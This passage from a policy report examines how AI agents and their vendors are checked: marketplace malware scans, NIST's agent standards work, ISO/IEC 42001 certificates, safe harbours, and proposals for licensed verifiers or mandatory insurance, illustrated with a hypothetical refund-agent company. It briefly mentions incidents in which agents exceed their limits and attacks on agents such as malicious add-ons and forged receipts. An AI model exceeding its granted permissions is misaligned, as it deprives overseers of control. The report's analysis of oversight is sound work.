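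An operator may also charge for safety checks. Anthropic opened a marketplace for Claude add-ons to companies on its Team plan in February 2026, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026). In August it began scanning the add-ons for malicious code, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which has a minimum of 20 seats. Anthropic tells other customers to read the code themselves. To get the scan, a ten-person company, which is less likely to have a security expert, would have to pay for twice as many seats as it needs.

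Marketplace operators that sell their own agents have a further conflict of interest. Microsoft offers its own agents in the same store as its partners' and promises that all third-party agents go through rigorous validation. It could delay a competitor's listing, or hold a competitor to a rule that it doesn't enforce on its own agents. It can also change the rules without anyone else's approval. There is no evidence that Microsoft has used its reviews against a rival, but an outside appeal process would make such abuse harder.

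There is also no evidence that any of these marketplaces has tightened or loosened its reviews in response to another. ClawHub added scans after attackers exploited it, and nothing links Salesforce's new fees or the paid assessments for Microsoft's badge to a competitor's decision. Salesforce does compete for small developers through a $50 million fund for companies that build on AgentExchange. Wall presents the fund as a counterweight to strict security reviews, which small firms struggle to pass. If the fund pays for better engineering, Salesforce could attract more agents without lowering its requirements.

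Outsiders might not notice if a marketplace loosened its review. Microsoft publishes a history of changes to its listing rules, which researchers could compare with the dates of rivals' announcements. But it keeps the pass marks for its certification badge secret, so it could lower them without changing the published requirements.

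## Government standards and proposals to license private verifiers

The US standards agency NIST usually publishes drafts and collects comments before it finishes a document. This takes longer, but it lets outsiders see what changes, whereas Microsoft keeps its pass marks secret. NIST started a programme for agents on 17 February 2026 with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme aims to support industry-led standards and open-source protocols, and to fund research on agents' security and identity. According to *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST's own role in standard-setting is to produce voluntary guidelines that inform the standards industry writes. The plan doesn't include a NIST certificate for agents.

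### What NIST has produced since February

Most of the output so far comes from consultations. In January, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked how to measure and improve agents' security. In May, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reported wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. Respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help companies share information and promote standards.

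A second consultation concerns how an agent proves who it is and what it may do. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked whether the agency should build a demonstration that applies existing identity standards to agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that it drew more than 600 responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, now offers a summary of the comments and a resource hub on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre is still collecting views and has yet to draft a project description.

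The most useful result for a company like Tallis may be NIST's August blog post, *Back to the Future*. It warns against giving an agent a person's password. If a shop let the refund agent log in as the store manager, its records could not show which of them had approved a refund. The post recommends giving each agent its own identity, with narrow permissions that expire quickly. It also warns that people who get too many approval requests start to click "allow" by habit. An auditor could confirm that a human approves every refund and still miss that nobody reads the requests. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

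Some related work predates the initiative or runs alongside it. Since 2025 NIST has been planning "overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses. One would cover single agents and another groups of agents, but NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists both as proposed use cases. (A presidential order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term in newer titles includes ordinary AI.) NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents exceed their limits, mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. In November NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and invited comments until 18 December.

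After ten months, NIST still has no standard for agents that Tallis could pass or fail. Meanwhile, private schemes are signing up vendors and auditors. If one of them comes to dominate the market, its owner may treat NIST's guidance as just another document to map the scheme's rules onto.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Organisations can already get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management-system standard that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to assess risks to the people its AI systems affect as well as to itself. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation decides which ones apply and explains why it has left out the rest. ISO and IEC leave certification to separate bodies, which audit the organisation in two stages. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

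The certificate applies to the management system within a stated scope. An auditor would check that Tallis has a procedure for assessing the harm from wrong refunds, and that staff follow it. Like AIUC-1's published requirements, the standard sets no maximum failure rate, so Tallis could hold a valid certificate even if its agent often paid refunds wrongly. General rules for management-system certificates forbid companies from putting the mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself is certified. But Tallis can advertise the certificate on its website, where a hurried buyer may conclude that the agent itself is certified.

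These auditors work under more rules than the auditors of most young schemes. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers all management-system audits, bars a certification body from selling consultancy on the systems it certifies. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements. Audit teams must have relevant knowledge of AI, and the certification body must work out how much time an audit needs, which makes it harder to win clients by offering a shorter one.

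National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the US, enforce these rules. They inspect a certification body's files, watch its auditors at work with clients, and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. This is stronger than a scheme owner approving its own auditors. However, accreditation bodies earn fees from the certification bodies they oversee, so the issuer-pays problem applies to them too. EU law allows each country only one accreditation body and forbids these bodies to compete. The US has several, which gives certification bodies more opportunity to shop among them, although accreditation bodies from different countries inspect each other.

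Tallis still chooses and pays its certification body, whereas the Gujarat regulator assigned auditors at random. Accreditation bodies mostly review audits without repeating them. Accreditation is also optional, so a firm without it can sell Tallis a document headed "ISO/IEC 42001 certificate". The retailer would notice only if it checked for the accreditation body's mark.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

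A government can make a voluntary standard compulsory for its suppliers by writing it into contracts. NIST's SP 800-171, for example, lists security requirements for companies that handle sensitive government information. The Pentagon has required many contractors to follow it since the end of 2017, but for years largely relied on them to report their own compliance. In November 2025 it began phasing in a programme, CMMC, which requires many of them to be assessed by an outside firm. This creates demand for assessments but doesn't make the assessors independent, because contractors choose and pay them. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects NIST's standards for agents to influence procurement and bank supervision too, but the current drafts and consultation papers are too preliminary for a contract to require.

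Courts can also give weight to a standard when they decide whether a company took reasonable care. A company that followed a respected standard has useful evidence, but it can still lose. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs without working radios lost their barges in a storm that weather broadcasts had forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a US appeals court held the owners liable anyway because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could reason the same way if every vendor of refund agents held the same lax certificate.

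In the closest AI example, a small case from 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision did not depend on any AI standard, but a company in a similar case could now offer a certificate as evidence of care, and its opponent could ask what the auditor tested. Such evidence may matter more if the US government acts on its recent interest in liability. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported in October that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

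Scheme owners can face liability as well. In *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000), a Washington State appeals court upheld a verdict against a swimming-pool trade association after a man was paralysed in a diving accident. The association's standard had allowed that kind of diving board on a pool too shallow for it. A similar judgment against the owner of an agent standard would give other owners a financial reason to be strict, though it might also lead some to write vaguer rules.

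A legal safe harbour offers more certainty, because a statute says in advance what protection a company gets for following a standard. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives businesses a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they reasonably conform to a recognised security framework. A Texas AI law, in force since January 2026, takes a similar approach. It bans a short list of deliberate abuses, but gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. A mistaken refund would not normally fall under those bans, so the Texas defence is of little use to Tallis.

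Both states accept more than one framework, so companies could again shop for the most lenient one. If a lax framework earns the same protection as a strict one, companies have no legal reason to choose the strict one. Similarly, the shared baseline in coffee lets a roaster count beans from a cheaper scheme toward the same target.

The EU AI Act is more selective. It gives a presumption of conformity to companies that follow a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then assume that a company's system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary. The presumption matters most for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. The standards missed their original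 deadline of April 2025, and in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone most of the high-risk rules from August of that year to December 2027 or later. Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a company the presumption. That standard leaves organisations a lot of freedom to set their own objectives, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights, so European standards bodies have been writing a separate quality management standard.

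The mechanism is already used for internet-connected radio equipment. In January 2025 the Commission cited a set of security standards called EN 18031. The standards permitted devices that let users go without a password, but the Commission withheld the presumption of conformity from those devices. It thus rejected a lax clause and kept the rest, whereas a private buyer who accepts a certificate usually has to accept the whole standard behind it.

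### Three ways to organise private checking

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans for outside assessment. The academic and policy proposals behind these efforts differ mainly in what a verifier would lose by being lenient.

| Proposal | Who writes the detailed rules | Whom the AI company pays | What a lenient checker could lose |
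|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Licensed private regulators | The regulator it chooses | Its licence |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers, as conditions of cover | The insurer it chooses | Its own capital, up to the policy's limit |
| Private standards | Standards bodies that work by consensus | An auditor it chooses, if any | Its reputation, and accreditation if it has any |

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. Under their proposal, the government would set the required outcomes, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete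 to find cheaper and better ways to achieve those outcomes. For refund agents, the government might allow one serious failure per 50,000 refunds. One regulator might enforce that limit with hostile tests before launch, and another with continuous monitoring.

Tallis could still look for the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking whether each regulator achieves the required outcomes and withdrawing the licences of those that don't. This would work best for common failures. Suppose one regulator's clients handle 500,000 refunds a year, so the limit allows ten serious failures, but their agents fail at twice the allowed rate, or about 20 times a year. Clients exactly at the limit would have 20 or more failures in only about three years out of a thousand, so the evidence against the regulator would be strong. If the clients handled only 50,000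 refunds, the evidence would be much weaker, because the government would expect about two failures, and clients at the limit would have two or more in about a quarter of years.

The government could not usefully judge private regulators by counting disasters that might happen once in several decades. It would have to judge their methods, which takes some of the expertise the proposal assumes the government lacks. It might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a regulator with hundreds of clients, as browser makers hesitated before removing Symantec.

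Legislators have begun to consider licensing private verifiers. AI Frontiers describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organisations" to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body.

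Unlike Hadfield and Clark's plan, which makes oversight compulsory, SB 813 would let a developer that disliked every verifier stay out. A developer that found a lenient verifier would gain legal protection along with its certificate. The people it harmed would lose some of their ability to sue, so a weak audit could remove another check on the developer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

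Connecticut has gone furthest, with a pilot in the AI law it passed in 2026. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, and a public policy institute will evaluate the results (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). BABL AI, an AI audit firm, says the pilot starts on 1 July 2027. A certificate would help a company in court but would not shield it completely. With at most five verifiers, the department could compare their findings on similar products. It could also learn a lot about how companies shop for lenient verifiers by recording which ones they leave and why.

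An AI Frontiers essay, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers under these laws. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money, whereas a verifier might lose only a client. AIUC's insurance, by comparison, is voluntary.

A developer could still choose the insurer that scrutinizes it least. Having to pay for losses should discourage insurers from being too lax, but they pay only up to the policy's limit. Suppose a developer carries $100 million of cover, and an accident would cost the public $10 billion. The insurer would gain from a safeguard that made the accident less likely, but not from one that only reduced the damage to $2 billion, because it would pay $100 million either way. The law would therefore need to set a high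 minimum for cover. It would also need to stop developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries and require insurers to hold enough capital to pay.

Cyber insurance shows that insurers can be slow to use their influence. Many sold cheap policies on the basis of short questionnaires until ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, then began to require precautions such as a second login step. They learned what to require only because claims were frequent, and insurers of rare AI disasters would have few claims to learn from.

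Insurers may not want to cover AI at all. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers adding exclusions for AI and lacking the loss data they need to set prices. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents and, for the largest losses, a government backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Requiring developers to carry insurance without such help could keep small developers off the market because nobody would insure them. With a backstop, insurers and developers would have less to lose from a catastrophe, so the government would need to attach its own safety conditions.

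In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) suggests that the leading developers set up a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it covers. It would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Because members would share the cost of each other's accidents, each would have a reason to object to a careless rival. With a single mutual, developers could not switch to a more lenient insurer. Members could still agree to keep the standards low, though outside directors or a government supervisor might prevent this. Dattani co-founded AIUC, and LawAI has published a post on the insurance market by someone else who works at AIUC, so some of the case for insurance comes from people who sell it. The post does raise the possibility that verification could turn into box-ticking.

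In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend a more decentralised approach, in which AI companies voluntarily adopt standards developed by consensus in open bodies that include companies, academics and civil society. Such standards draw on the people who know the technology best, can change quickly and can apply across borders. Because adoption is voluntary, rival standards can also test different methods, and market competition can show which work. Mueller and Yoo call this a "second-best" solution. They acknowledge the risk of industry capture and races to the bottom, but argue that critics should compare private standards with actual regulation, since no ideal regulator is available.

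The comparison is fair, and the slow pace of government work on agents gives it some support. Mueller and Yoo's precedents are less convincing. They cite the internet, mobile networks and encryption, where standards have been very successful, but many of those standards helped products work together, so a company that ignored them hurt itself first. A company that skips a safety test, however, may save money while its customers bear the risk, as when shops don't ask shoppers to confirm an agent's purchase.

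The defence also covers only some of the current schemes. It applies to open bodies that work by consensus, but doesn't extend easily to AIUC-1, which a single company owns, or to the rules that Microsoft and Salesforce write for their own marketplaces.

Under this approach, any vendor could choose an easier standard or adopt none. Informed buyers and courts would be the main restraints. Mueller and Yoo also rely on careful design of the standards bodies and on "strategic government support". Public buyers could provide that support by naming one standard, or a strict minimum, in their procurement rules and asking for evidence of what the auditor tested.

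### Which companies the Illinois audits reach

A law Illinois adopted in July 2026 will require large frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models, to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first US state law to require such audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The audit duty does not apply to ordinary agent vendors. California's similar law defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Tallis builds its agent on another company's model and would fall far below thresholds of that size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train models and also sell agents, so audits of their safety practices may cover some work that also makes their agents safer.

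A retailer should not treat an audit of the developer as evidence about Tallis. Even if the developer's safeguards against catastrophic misuse are excellent, the refund agent could still accept a forged receipt because Tallis gave it poor instructions or too much access to the payment system.
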